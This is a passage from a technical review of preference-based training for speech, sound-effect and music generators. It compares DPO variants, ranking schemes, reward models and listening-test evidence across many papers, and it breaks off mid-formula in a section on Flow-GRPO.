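All three measures improved, but the second stage also added 35,000 training steps. No comparison run used the same number of steps with 64 clips chosen at random, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from selection. CLAP and TuneJury were also used in the selection, so gains on those two measures are unsurprising. The evaluation included no listeners, although the reward was meant to represent them.

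An earlier version of the system shows that a reward based on real preferences can introduce faults. TuneJury's scores for complete songs partly reflected whether someone was singing, which people may well prefer. A generator trained with these scores began adding voice-like sounds to music that was supposed to be instrumental. Its Fréchet audio distance (lower is better) was 0.515, compared with 0.337 when the scores were computed after software had removed the vocals.

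### The value of a human label

Across speech, music and sound effects, models trained with human labels usually sound better to listeners than the models they started from, but that alone does not show how much the labels contributed. A fine-tuned model has also had more training steps, often on new prompts and its own output, and its developers have usually picked the best of several versions. An automatic judge might have supplied equally useful labels for much less money.

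Each experiment controls for part of this. Liao and colleagues kept the clips the same and removed the feedback, but did not compare it with automatic feedback. Chen and colleagues found little difference between listeners' labels and simulated ones, but their simulator had learned from ratings by hundreds of people. Their result suggests that old human labels can replace new ones, at least for finding obvious faults. The most persuasive case for the labels comes from Cideron and colleagues, who added user preferences to a model that had stopped improving on automatic rewards. But a second automatic reward, such as a general score for musical appeal, might have helped at that stage too.

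A cleaner experiment would use one set of pairs labeled three times, once by listeners, once by an automatic judge and once at random. The researchers would train a copy of the same model on each version for the same number of steps, and new listeners would compare the results without knowing which was which. The copy trained on random labels would show the effect of training alone, and the difference between the other two would show what listeners' labels add over the automatic judge's.

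The training would be cheap by current standards, but the listening test would be expensive because it needs so many comparisons. If a model trained on human labels beat one trained on automatic labels 55% of the time, researchers would need about 800 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cideron and colleagues collected 303 comparisons for each pair of models, and these were not fully independent because three raters judged each prompt. Shin and colleagues spread 596 votes over nine systems. Tests of that size can detect a large improvement over an untrained base model, but they would often miss the smaller difference between two sources of labels.

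## Training speech synthesis on automatically built preference pairs

Developers of speech synthesisers can build hundreds of thousands of preference pairs without human listeners, for little more than the cost of generating the speech. Each method relies on an assumption about which sample in a pair is better, and that assumption is sometimes wrong.

### Four ways to build a pair

The simplest method uses a recording as the chosen clip and the model's own reading of the same sentence as the rejected one. Recordings are usually better, though some are noisy or mumbled. The model may still not learn what makes them better, because recordings also differ from synthetic speech in ways that have little to do with quality. *MSpoofTTS* (2026) found that the tokens of recordings and synthetic speech differ statistically even in segments of ten tokens. A model could learn to distinguish the two by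 such differences without learning to speak more clearly.

Alternatively, developers generate several clips of the same sentence, score them, and pair the best with the worst. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025), in *Koel-TTS*, rank clips using speech recognition and speaker verification, while *JoyVoice* (2025) pairs every error-free token sequence with every sequence that contains errors. A better score doesn't always mean a better clip. In *GEPARD* (2026), on a synthesiser for live dialogue, training on pairs ranked by a speech recogniser, without a penalty for clips that were too long or too short, produced a model that stopped at the first frame. Ranking also misses qualities that the score doesn't measure. Shin and colleagues used human labels for prosody because they found no reliable automatic measure of it.

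Emotional speech allows a third kind of pair, in which the chosen clip has the requested emotion and the rejected clip has a different one. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Emo-DPO* that ordinary training shows a synthesiser only one emotion for each sentence, so it never learns the subtle differences between emotions. Their method uses DPO to favour the preferred emotion over less preferred ones. This assumes that each clip conveys its labelled emotion. In the acted recordings described earlier, listeners' most common label differed from the intended emotion 21% of the time, and a pair built from one of these mismatched recordings could teach the model the wrong delivery.

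Developers can also damage a good clip on purpose, for example by repeating a word, cutting off the ending or swapping in another speaker's voice. This leaves little doubt about which clip is worse, but the damage may not resemble mistakes the model actually makes. If a synthesiser never changes voice mid-sentence, it learns little from a pair in which the worse clip does.

### Recordings against generated speech

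*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first papers on training a speech generator with preference pairs. Its synthesiser has two stages. A language model turns text into the first of eight layers of codes, and a second network fills in the other seven, guided by a three-second sample of the target voice. The second network was trained on first-layer codes from recordings, but in use it receives codes from the language model. This mismatch makes the speech worse. Replacing the codes from recordings with generated ones raised the WER from 5.9% to 7.2% and lowered the SIM from 0.93 to 0.87.

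To reduce the mismatch, the researchers took 50,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They used each recording's first-layer codes as the chosen output and the language model's codes for the same text as the rejected output. In a check of 100 pairs, listeners preferred the speech made from the recording's codes in 71% of pairs and the speech made from generated codes in 8%, with the rest tied. The researchers trained the model with DPO, generated new rejected outputs with the updated model, and trained again.

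| Model | WER | SIM | Quality rating (1 to 5) | Voice similarity rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.2% | 0.87 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| More imitation of the same recordings | 8.0% | 0.88 | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| PPO with a reward model | 7.1% | 0.89 | 3.60 | 3.87 |
| DPO, round 1 | 6.7% | 0.88 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 3.67 | 3.40 |
| DPO, round 3 | 6.0% | 0.90 | 3.73 | 3.93 |

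Further training on the recordings alone (second row) did not help, so the gains from DPO came from contrasting the recordings with the model's own output.

Whether DPO or PPO does better depends on the measure. After one round, DPO had the lower word error rate but PPO had the higher ratings. DPO needed three rounds to overtake PPO's ratings on LibriSpeech, and PPO stayed slightly ahead on a second test set with unfamiliar speakers. Only six people rated each system, so the small gaps in ratings mean little.

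A fourth round of DPO made the model worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the rejected outputs had become too similar to the recordings for the comparison to be useful. Repeated training may also have moved the model too far from its starting point, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. After one pass through the data, training on 250,000 pairs brought no larger gains than training on 50,000.

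### Ranking the model's own samples

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason for that plateau in *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*. They trained a 1.15-billion-parameter synthesiser on 55,000 hours of English speech and compared two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the chosen clip was a recording and the rejected clip was a random sample from the model. For the second, the model generated ten clips for each text, and they ranked the clips by SIM, using the top 20% as chosen and the bottom 20% as rejected.

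Ranked samples gave better WER, SIM and predicted MOS at all three values of β that the researchers tried. With recordings as the chosen clips, the model ordered 99.9% of pairs correctly after 20 updates. Recorded and generated codes were so easy to tell apart that the model could learn almost nothing from the remaining pairs. If the same happened in SpeechAlign, another 200,000 pairs of this kind would have added little.

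The researchers also varied the score used for ranking. Ranking by any one of the three measures improved all three, but each improved most when it was the one used for ranking. The researchers therefore combined the three rankings.

| Speech | WER | SIM | Predicted MOS (UTMOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.5% | 0.635 | 3.80 |
| After preference training | 3.0% | 0.667 | 4.23 |
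| Real recordings | 1.8% | 0.625 | 4.08 |

The synthetic speech scored higher than real recordings on SIM and predicted MOS, but this doesn't mean that it was better than real speech. A synthesiser can copy the microphone and room of the sample it imitates, whereas another recording of the same person may differ in both. The training pairs were also chosen partly by their UTMOS scores, so a high UTMOS score was to be expected. Tian and colleagues report that the improvement carried over when they repeated the evaluation with scoring models they had not used in training.

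DPO also made the clips longer. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens reduced this effect, but it also reduced the gains in the other measures, so the researchers left the correction out. GEPARD's failure was the opposite, with clips shrinking to almost no length. Training unintentionally changed the duration of the speech in both cases, so duration is worth checking whatever the ranking score.

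A strong synthesiser rarely makes mistakes on ordinary sentences, and WER cannot rank ten clips that all score zero. INTP, a preference dataset from 2025, therefore concentrates on difficult material, such as tongue twisters, repeated words, sentences that mix languages, and voices speaking a different language from the one in the sample. Its developers adapted DPO to several types of synthesiser and report gains in intelligibility, naturalness, voice similarity and audio quality. The pairs also helped synthesisers that were more intelligible to begin with.

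### Finding the error within an utterance

Suppose a ten-second clip is excellent except for one mispronounced word lasting half a second. With the Audio8-TTS tokeniser, the word takes up about 11 of the clip's 215 frames. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the codes, so if this is the rejected clip, training lowers the probability of the 204 good frames along with the 11 bad ones. Over many pairs, the effect on good passages partly cancels because similar passages also occur in chosen clips, but this takes a lot of data. *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward* (2025) also criticises preference training on whole utterances as too coarse.

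*Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FPO, a method that limits the loss to the part of the clip that went wrong. To build ranked pairs, the researchers score each clip for intelligibility, quality, voice similarity and duration, and keep pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then locate the errors. For a mispronunciation or a misplaced silence, only the affected segment counts towards the loss. For a repetition or a cut-off sentence, everything from the start of the error counts, because the rest of the clip usually goes wrong too.

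Software found most of these errors, but professional annotators marked the unnatural pauses, so the method is not fully automatic. The table compares FPO with whole-utterance DPO, both starting from the synthesiser CosyVoice. A bad case is a clip with a WER above 20% or a predicted MOS below 3.

| Method | Training utterances | Mandarin character error rate | English WER | Bad cases, Mandarin | Bad cases, English |
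|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | None | 8.26% | 6.97% | 31% | 24% |
| DPO | 1,000 | 7.76% | 6.54% | 17% | 13% |
| DPO | 5,000 | 4.14% | 3.85% | 9% | 8% |
| FPO | 1,000 | 3.92% | 3.15% | 8% | 5% |
| FPO | 5,000 | 3.11% | 2.56% | 3% | 2% |

With 1,000 utterances, FPO did slightly better than DPO with 5,000. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that marking errors within a clip is harder than labelling the whole clip, so needing fewer utterances may not mean less work. FPO barely changed the overall sound. On Mandarin, predicted MOS rose from 3.74 to 3.83 and SIM from 0.65 to 0.66, while UNO, the method with uncertainty weights described earlier, reached 3.94 and 0.70. Voice and recording quality run through the entire clip, so a label for the whole utterance suits them better.

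*Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (Kotoge and Sasaki, 2026) presents TKTO, a method that doesn't need annotations of individual tokens. TKTO gives targeted tokens a reward 12.8 times stronger and can use six times as much training data. Kotoge and Sasaki report a 39% improvement in accuracy on difficult Japanese speech and a 54% reduction in the character error rate.

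### Skipped and invented words

Speech models that generate one token at a time sometimes skip, repeat or invent words. This can happen when a model fails to track its position in the text. *AlignDPO* (Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a 530-million-parameter model that track this position. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a language model draws on at each step, and in 3 of this model's 336 heads, the focus moved steadily through the text from left to right as the speech progressed.

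The researchers built 156,000 pairs, selecting clips by WER, voice similarity and how well the audio lined up with the text. They then added a term to the DPO loss that is low when the three heads move through the text in order. This term applies only to the chosen clips, because the heads may follow a faulty path in the rejected ones.

| Model | WER | Clips flagged for skipped, repeated or invented words | Clips with at least four such content words |
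|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.2% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 7.0% | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| AlignDPO | 5.2% | 11.3% | 0.6% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary DPO, and the extra term added a smaller but statistically significant gain. Only about half of the clips the detector flags contain a real error, but people who checked 53 clips from each model found the same ranking, with 24 faulty clips before DPO, 10 after ordinary DPO and 5 after DPO with the extra term.

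Forcing the heads to focus more sharply did not keep reducing errors, since a head can focus sharply on the wrong word. When Zhou and colleagues applied the extra term during ordinary training instead, the heads became extremely sharp, but the detector still flagged 28.6% of clips. Limiting the term to chosen clips made no clear difference on short sentences, but it lowered WER from 30.2% to 27.0% on 500 long and difficult ones. All these results come from one model and one tokeniser.

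### Whether better examples help

In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested whether clearer chosen clips lead to clearer speech. They trained two synthesisers, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, on preference pairs. The rejected clip was the model's own output, and the chosen clip was either a recording or speech from Qwen3-TTS, a larger and more accurate synthesiser.

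Converting a recording into a synthesiser's codes loses some detail, and the synthesiser's decoder then determines how those codes sound. The researchers measured the effect by converting the chosen clips into CosyVoice's codes and back into sound. The original recordings were more intelligible than CosyVoice's speech, but conversion removed most of this advantage. It also raised their predicted quality from 4.07 to 4.35, almost the same as CosyVoice's 4.36. As training examples for CosyVoice, the converted recordings were therefore hardly better than its own output. Speech from Qwen3-TTS kept its advantage in intelligibility, with a WER of 2.7% before conversion and 2.9% after, compared with 4.2% for CosyVoice.

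The training results followed the same pattern. With recordings as the chosen clips, DPO raised CosyVoice's WER from 3.87% to 4.59% on sentences from LibriTTS, the source of the recordings. With Qwen3-TTS clips as the chosen clips, DPO lowered it from 3.87% to 3.27%. Vu and colleagues also cite a finding from Koel-TTS that the default version of DPO degenerated when recordings were the chosen clips.

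The synthetic clips from Qwen3-TTS may have helped because they were clearer, or because they were closer to what CosyVoice could already produce. Before training, each of their tokens was on average about 1.6 times as probable under CosyVoice as each token of the recordings. Separating the two explanations would require clips that are equally clear but differ in how probable they are under CosyVoice.

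The researchers also tried a gentler approach, in which the chosen clip began with the expert's tokens and the synthesiser completed it. Later in training, they switched to full expert clips. With recordings, this reduced the damage DPO did to CosyVoice, lowering WER from 4.59% to 4.26%, but with Qwen3-TTS clips it raised WER from 3.27% to 4.27%. Training GPT-SoVITS with three different losses gave exactly the same WER, SIM and predicted quality on the LibriTTS test as the untrained model. This match is hard to explain without an error in evaluation or reporting, so those results deserve little weight.

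### Sensitivity to β and the falling likelihood of chosen speech

In DPO, β multiplies the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected clips, so a smaller β means the gap must grow wider before training stops widening it. A gap of 50 brings the loss down to 0.007 when β = 0.1, but the gap must reach 500 when β = 0.01, and the model can then move much further from the reference model.

Vu and colleagues compared DPO with three other losses at both values, using CosyVoice and recordings. WPO is a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs that are probable under the current model. The other two score each clip separately. If u = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), with u_c for the chosen clip and u_r for the rejected one, they are

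APO-zero loss = 1 − σ(u_c) + σ(u_r)

NCA loss = −log σ(u_c) − ½ log σ(−u_c) − ½ log σ(−u_r)

Once the rejected clip is very improbable, making it less probable barely changes the APO-zero or NCA loss, so further changes in either loss come mainly from the chosen clip. The APO-zero loss keeps falling as that clip becomes more probable, while the NCA loss is lowest after a limited rise, at u_c = log 2. The DPO loss, by contrast, can fall even when both clips become less probable.

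| Loss | β | WER, LibriTTS | WER, Seed-TTS test | Change in log-probability per token of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 3.87% | 4.27% | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.35 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | 63.02% | −3.47 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81% | 6.58% | −0.30 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57% | 49.08% | −3.47 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | 3.70% | +0.08 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | 3.77% | +0.06 |
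| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | 3.74% | +0.03 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | 3.39% | +0.06 |

At β = 0.01, DPO made a typical token in the recordings about 32 times less probable, even though the recordings were the chosen clips. The model's own earlier outputs became even less probable. The lost probability went to other sequences that the pairs did not cover, many of which were evidently unintelligible.

Tian and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.01, the value at which DPO failed for Vu and colleagues. But Tian and colleagues paired generated clips with each other, and stopped after about 350 updates with large batches. The settings of Vu and colleagues imply roughly 36,000 updates of two pairs each, at a learning rate more than three times as high. A low β lets a model move further from the reference model, and longer training gives it more opportunity to do so, so a value that works in one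 experiment may fail in another.

The likelihood of chosen speech can fall without harm. When CosyVoice learned from Qwen3-TTS clips with DPO at β = 0.1, the log-probability of those clips fell by 0.32 per token, nearly as much as for the recordings, yet WER improved on both test sets. Conversely, training GPT-SoVITS on recordings with APO-zero made them more probable, but its WER on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. Developers can use likelihood to see how training has changed a model, but they need to test the speech itself to see whether it improved. Some also add safeguards to DPO. *MPO* (Xia et al., 2025), for example, combines preferences on several qualities with regularisation against the degradation typical of DPO.

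Nearly all of these figures are point estimates for English speech from small models, such as CosyVoice, which has only 300 million parameters. The difference between 3.67% and 3.77% could easily be chance. The rise from 4.59% to 29.78% is far too large to be chance, but testing two values of β does not show where the safe range begins.

### Clearer speech and more natural speech

Most of this evidence concerns intelligibility. The comparison of recordings with ranked samples, the effect of re-encoding and the sensitivity to β all rely on speech recognisers and other automatic measures. These results show how to produce speech with fewer wrong words, but such speech can still sound monotonous, as Shin and colleagues' GRPO model did.

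Evidence about naturalness comes from a few small listening tests. Yao and colleagues had 15 people compare clips. The listeners preferred FPO to ordinary DPO in 44% of comparisons, preferred DPO in 29% and judged the rest ties. The result is encouraging, but repeated words and strange pauses also make a clip sound unnatural, so listeners may have preferred FPO mainly because it removed such errors.

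Zhou and colleagues separated the two by using only clips they had checked for skipped, repeated and invented words. Their 15 listeners still preferred AlignDPO to ordinary DPO in 46% of comparisons, preferred DPO in 34% and had no preference in 20%. Both models had trained on the same pairs, so the extra term seems to have improved the delivery as well as the words, perhaps by making the timing steadier. The listeners also preferred AlignDPO to the starting model, in 55% of comparisons against 28%, which suggests that the automatically built pairs and the extra term together made the speech more natural. But the test covered only 30 sentences and did not compare ordinary DPO with the starting model, so it does not show how much training on the pairs would have helped without the extra term.

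## Training sound-effect and music models on automatic rankings

Sound effects and instrumental music have no transcript, so developers can't check them by counting wrong words as they can with synthesised speech. Instead, they rank clips with learned scores, most often the CLAP score, which measures how well a clip matches its description. Most sound-effect and music generators are diffusion or flow models, and the ordinary DPO loss does not work on them.

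### Comparing errors instead of probabilities

The DPO loss requires the log-probability of a finished clip. An audio token model can compute it, but a diffusion model can reach the same clip along countless paths from noise to audio, and summing the probability over all of them is infeasible.

Majumder and colleagues trained Tango 2, a text-to-audio diffusion model, with a version of DPO that other researchers had derived for diffusion models. This version treats the whole denoising path as the output, so the log-probability becomes a sum over small steps. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the noise the network predicts. The log-probability of a step falls with its squared distance from that mean, so apart from a constant and a weight, it equals minus the network's squared prediction error.

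Two approximations make this practical. Developers do not know which path led to a clip, so they approximate it by adding random noise to the finished clip, as in ordinary training. They also train on one randomly chosen step at a time, which minimises an upper bound on the original loss.

Hung and colleagues adapted the result to TangoFlux, their flow model, by replacing the error in the predicted noise with the error in the predicted direction from recording to noise. The loss is

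loss = −log σ( −β · [ (e_c − e_c,ref) − (e_r − e_r,ref) ] )

where e_c and e_r are the policy's squared errors on noisy versions of the chosen and rejected clips, and the terms marked "ref" are the reference model's errors on the same inputs. The loss falls when the policy gets better at predicting the chosen clip, or worse at predicting the rejected one.

Suppose all four errors start at 1.0, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training then raises the policy's error on the chosen clip to 1.1 and its error on the rejected clip to 1.5. With β = 1, the value inside σ is −(0.1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.51 even though the model now fits the chosen clip worse. In practice the errors differ by much less and β is much larger. With β = 2,000, the value Majumder and colleagues chose, a difference of 0.001 between the two increases lowers the loss to 0.13 if every step has a weight of 1.

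Hung and colleagues counter this problem by adding e_c, the error on the chosen clip, to the loss. In the example with β = 1, the total falls from 1.69 to 1.61. A model that kept the chosen clip's error at 1.0 and raised the rejected clip's to 1.4 would have the same gap, and so the same DPO loss, but a lower total of 1.51. The extra term therefore favours solutions that keep the chosen clip's error low, but it does not stop that error from rising.

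In their experiment, errors on both chosen and rejected clips did grow over repeated rounds on a fixed set of pairs. This happened with either loss, but more slowly with the extra term, which also led to higher CLAP scores and made little difference to two other measures. Benchmark results improved while the errors grew, so a worse fit to the chosen clips did not mean worse audio, just as a falling likelihood did not always mean worse speech.

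### Rejected clips from altered descriptions

Majumder and colleagues started from TANGO, the model that Liao and colleagues had trained on human labels in BATON. They also wanted to correct missing sounds and sounds in the wrong order, but without annotators.

The preference pairs came from three methods. In the first, TANGO generated sets of four clips for each of 14,000 captions, and the clip with the highest CLAP score in each set became the chosen one. In the second, GPT-4 made captions slightly wrong, for example by changing "People cheering and race cars racing by" to "Crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past". TANGO's clip for the altered caption became the rejected clip for the original. In the third, GPT-4 changed the order or the events in captions that describe a sequence, so that a sewing machine might start before a man speaks instead of after.

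The researchers used two CLAP models to score how well each clip matched its caption. They kept a pair only if the chosen clip scored well and the gap between the clips' scores was neither tiny nor huge. About 15,000 pairs remained, 62% of them from altered captions. Training consisted of one pass of imitation on the chosen clips and four passes of DPO, and took three and a half hours on two GPUs.

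The table includes label divergence, which papers usually call KL. This report renames it to avoid confusion with the KL penalty. A sound classifier assigns probabilities to labels such as "dog" or "rain", and label divergence measures how much its probabilities for the generated clip differ from those for a real recording with the same caption, so lower is better.

| Model | CLAP score | Label divergence | Fréchet audio distance | Quality rating (1 to 5) | Relevance rating (1 to 5) |
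|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANGO | 0.54 | 1.15 | 2.51 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
| Tango 2 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 2.69 | 3.99 | 4.07 |

Listeners rated Tango 2 higher on both quality and relevance, although its Fréchet audio distance was slightly worse. At least four people rated each clip, but the test covered only 50 captions.

There is much less evidence that the model learned to put sounds in the right order. On a benchmark of timing, the rate of ordering errors fell only from 88.2% to 87.0%. Relevance ratings rose by 0.32 for captions that describe a sequence and by 0.28 for the others. The largest gain, 0.61, came on captions with a single sound, where the model cannot misorder sounds or omit a second one. These subsets are small, but the results suggest a general improvement more than a specific correction of the two faults.

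The pairs may explain this. If TANGO usually gets the order wrong, many of the chosen clips probably had the wrong order too, and the CLAP filter was unlikely to catch them. *AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) cites earlier evidence that CLAP has trouble distinguishing "a dog barking before thunder" from "thunder before a dog barking".

### New pairs in every round

Hung and colleagues trained TangoFlux without altered captions. In each round, they drew 20,000 captions from a pool of 45,000 and had the current model generate five clips for each. They ranked the clips by CLAP score and trained the model on pairs of the best and worst. The updated model then generated the clips for the next round. They stopped after five rounds because the gains had levelled off.

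To test whether new pairs mattered, Hung and colleagues also trained a model for five rounds on the same set of pairs. Its CLAP score peaked in the second round and ended below its first-round value. The score of the model trained on new pairs rose until the fourth round, and its label divergence fell throughout. Hung and colleagues suggest that the model trained on fixed pairs over-optimised the reward. Each round replaces the reference model with the latest policy, so repeated rounds on the same pairs weaken the reference model's restraint. However, the model trained on new pairs was also trained on new captions in every round, about twice as many in total, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of new clips.

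Preference training raised TangoFlux's CLAP score from 0.431 to 0.480 and lowered its label divergence from 1.22 to 1.15 and its Fréchet distance from 80.2 to 75.1. The Fréchet distances are on a different scale from Tango 2's because a different network computed the embeddings.

Listeners compared the finished TangoFlux model with three others on 50 difficult prompts, each describing several sounds. For relevance, TangoFlux had an Elo score of 1,628 against 1,507 for Tango 2, so it would be expected to win about two comparisons in three. For quality, it led the runner-up, Stable Audio Open, by 57 points, an expected win rate of 58%. The listeners did not hear a version from before preference training, so these scores don't show how much of TangoFlux's lead came from the CLAP-ranked pairs.

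### Ranking and testing with related models

Hung and colleagues ranked clips with one version of CLAP and tested the model with a related version, which reduces the circularity in their results but does not remove it. If both versions are insensitive to the order of sounds, training cannot correct errors in that order and the test cannot detect them.

The circularity matters most in their comparison of three sets of preference pairs. The CLAP score was 0.431 without preference training. After one round of training, it was 0.453 with their own pairs, 0.448 with Tango 2's and 0.437 with pairs made from BATON's human labels. CLAP had helped to select the first two sets, which gave them an advantage on a CLAP test. The three sets also differed in their captions and in the models that generated the clips. Label divergence ranged only from 1.18 to 1.20. The comparison therefore doesn't establish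 that CLAP rankings are better training data than human labels.

CLAP scores also agree only modestly with human ratings. Kuan and colleagues tested five CLAP checkpoints on two collections of clips that people had rated for relevance, and found Spearman correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 on one and 0.38 to 0.48 on the other. Training on such a score can still help, as it did with MusicRL's imperfect reward model, but averaging over many examples does not remove the score's consistent errors.

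### Several rewards for music

A music clip can match its description and still sound muffled or lose the beat. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranked clips on three rewards, including a CLAP score for how well the clip matched the text and an Audiobox-Aesthetics prediction of production quality.

For the third reward, consistency, the researchers trained HuBERT, a network originally designed for speech, on music. It converts each short frame of audio into a vector, and they grouped these vectors into 1,024 clusters. The score is

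consistency = average over frames of max_c log p(c | frame)

where p(c | frame) is higher the closer the frame's vector lies to the centre of cluster c. A clip scores well if every moment resembles some familiar kind of musical sound. The formula doesn't compare one moment with the next, although HuBERT takes the surrounding audio into account when it produces each vector. Silence and noise can also score highly, so the researchers excluded clips with very high values.

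A flow model generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 descriptions. In each pair, the chosen clip beat the rejected one by a margin larger than 95% of all differences on one reward, and by at least the median difference on the other two. This gave 90,000 pairs, 30,000 for each reward. The table shows the effect of adding the rewards one at a time. Tempo variation is how much the estimated beats per minute differ between parts of a clip, so lower values mean a steadier tempo.

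| Rewards used in DPO | Predicted quality | CLAP score | Tempo variation | Fréchet audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.58 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| Text match | 7.80 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| Text match and quality | 8.33 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three | 8.26 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

Training on text match alone made the tempo less steady, but adding the consistency reward made it steadier than before training. The Fréchet distance worsened with every combination of rewards, so the music moved further from the reference collection, as it had for some generators optimised against TuneJury. Here, however, listeners judged the result.

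On 100 descriptions from MusicCaps, a public test set, five people compared each pair of clips. The trained model's net win rate over its starting model (wins minus losses) was 25 points overall, 24 for text match, 20 for musicality and 12 for audio quality, each with a margin of error of about 12 points. But both automatic metrics got worse on the full test set, where the Fréchet distance rose from 2.70 to 6.47 and the CLAP score fell from 0.29 to 0.28. The listeners may have noticed a better match to the text that the CLAP score didn't reflect, or better-sounding music may have raised their opinion of everything else.

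The method also adds the desired reward values to the text prompt, for example "Audio quality is 8.24". A model trained to use such prompts, without DPO, reached a predicted quality of 8.25 on MusicCaps, compared with 7.08 for the starting model and 8.10 for the fully trained one. DPO mainly made the tempo steadier, improving that score from 8.67 to 7.57 (lower is better). The listening test compared the full method with the plain starting model, so much of the 25-point lead may come from the prompts. Training the model only to imitate the chosen clips lowered predicted quality to 6.91 and made the tempo less steady.

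### Whole songs

DiffRhythm+ generates songs several minutes long from lyrics and a style prompt. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ranked its output with the SongEval reward model, or with Audiobox-Aesthetics for instrumentals, which SongEval cannot score. They paired the best and worst songs in each batch if the best scored above 3 on a five-point scale and at least 0.4 higher than the worst.

DPO raised the average score of 200 test songs from 2.86 to 3.19, and the share scoring 3 or more from 59.5% to 81.5%. The scale appears to be the one used to select the training pairs, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Using real songs as the chosen examples gave an average of only 2.94. Tian and colleagues had also found, for speech, that ranked samples from the model worked better than recordings.

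A minimum gap of 0.8 gave 3.04, and no minimum gave 3.15. A strict threshold therefore seems to discard useful pairs, though differences this small could be due to chance.

Thirty listeners, half of them music experts, rated DiffRhythm+ above the original DiffRhythm but below YuE, a larger model. Besides DPO, DiffRhythm+ had more balanced training data and a different way of specifying style. The listeners did not hear a version without DPO, so their ratings provide no evidence about its effect. Chen and colleagues also observe that several generators outscore real songs on some Audiobox measures, which casts doubt on high Audiobox scores.

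### Rewards from matched melodies and chords

In *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) built a reward without using listeners or a ready-made quality score. Their model plays chords to accompany a live melody, and must choose each chord before the note it will accompany is played. After a wrong chord, a model trained only by imitation tended to continue its progression and ignore the melody.

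The reward models were trained on 38,000 songs with annotated melodies and chords. For each melody, the chords from the same song were the good example, and chords from a randomly chosen other song were the bad one. One type of reward model converts the melody and chords into separate vectors and compares them, and it proved more sensitive to harmony. The other type processes the melody and chords together and evaluates timing better.

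Wu and colleagues then trained the accompaniment model with REINFORCE. The KL penalty used a teacher model that could see the whole melody instead of the usual reference model, so the accompaniment model had to learn to anticipate notes that only the teacher could see. Extra penalties discouraged silence, long-held chords and early endings.

| Model | Time that the melody note belongs to the chord | Variety of chord lengths |
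|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37% | 2.21 |
| Teacher, no reward models | 46% | 1.80 |
| ReaLchords | 48% | 1.35 |
| ReaLchords with rewards for short passages | 54% | 1.66 |
| Real songs | 71% | 2.19 |

The teacher accounts for more than half of the improvement in harmony, but the reward models also made an audible difference. In 192 comparisons by ten musicians, both versions of ReaLchords beat the model trained with the teacher alone. Both versions also recovered when the researchers shifted the melody to a distant key halfway through, while the imitation model did not.

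ReaLchords lost rhythmic variety, tending to hold chords for two or four beats, which rarely clashes. The training examples may have encouraged this, since chords from a random song are usually an obvious mismatch, and a reward model can learn to reject them without learning to distinguish a dull accompaniment from an inspired one.

### Searching at generation time

Developers can also use a reward without changing the model. Text2midi writes music as a sequence of notes instead of sound, and Roy, Puri and Herremans (2025), in *Text2midi-InferAlign*, added a search to it. A language model rewrites the user's description in five ways, and Text2midi starts a piece from each version. After every 100 tokens, the system scores the unfinished pieces and replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. The reward is

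R = CLAP score + 5 × share of notes that belong to the key

calculated against the original description, so a rewritten version cannot change the goal.

The CLAP score rose from 0.17 to 0.22, which is unsurprising because the search selects on CLAP. The share of pieces in the same tempo range as the original music rose from 30% to 39%, which is better evidence because the reward doesn't measure tempo directly. Roy and colleagues also report better results in a listening test, though it used only eight descriptions.

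It is unclear whether the step-by-step search works better than generating complete pieces and keeping the best one. In a test on 16 descriptions, the two approaches did equally well on tempo and differed by a single piece on the more lenient measure of key. Herremans and Roy note that the search adds computation to every request, a drawback for real-time use, but a developer can change the reward without retraining the model.

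### Making a flow model's steps random

GRPO requires a probability for every step, which a flow model normally doesn't provide. The same starting noise always produces the same clip, so training has no choices along the way to make more or less likely. *Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this with Flow-GRPO, which adds a little fresh noise at every step during training.

As before, z is the partly noisy clip, and t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for finished audio. If u is the direction that the network predicts, then n̂ = z + (1 − t) · u is its estimate of the noise in z. A step of size s is

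z_next = z − s · [ u + (k² / 2t) · n̂ ] + k · √s · fresh noise

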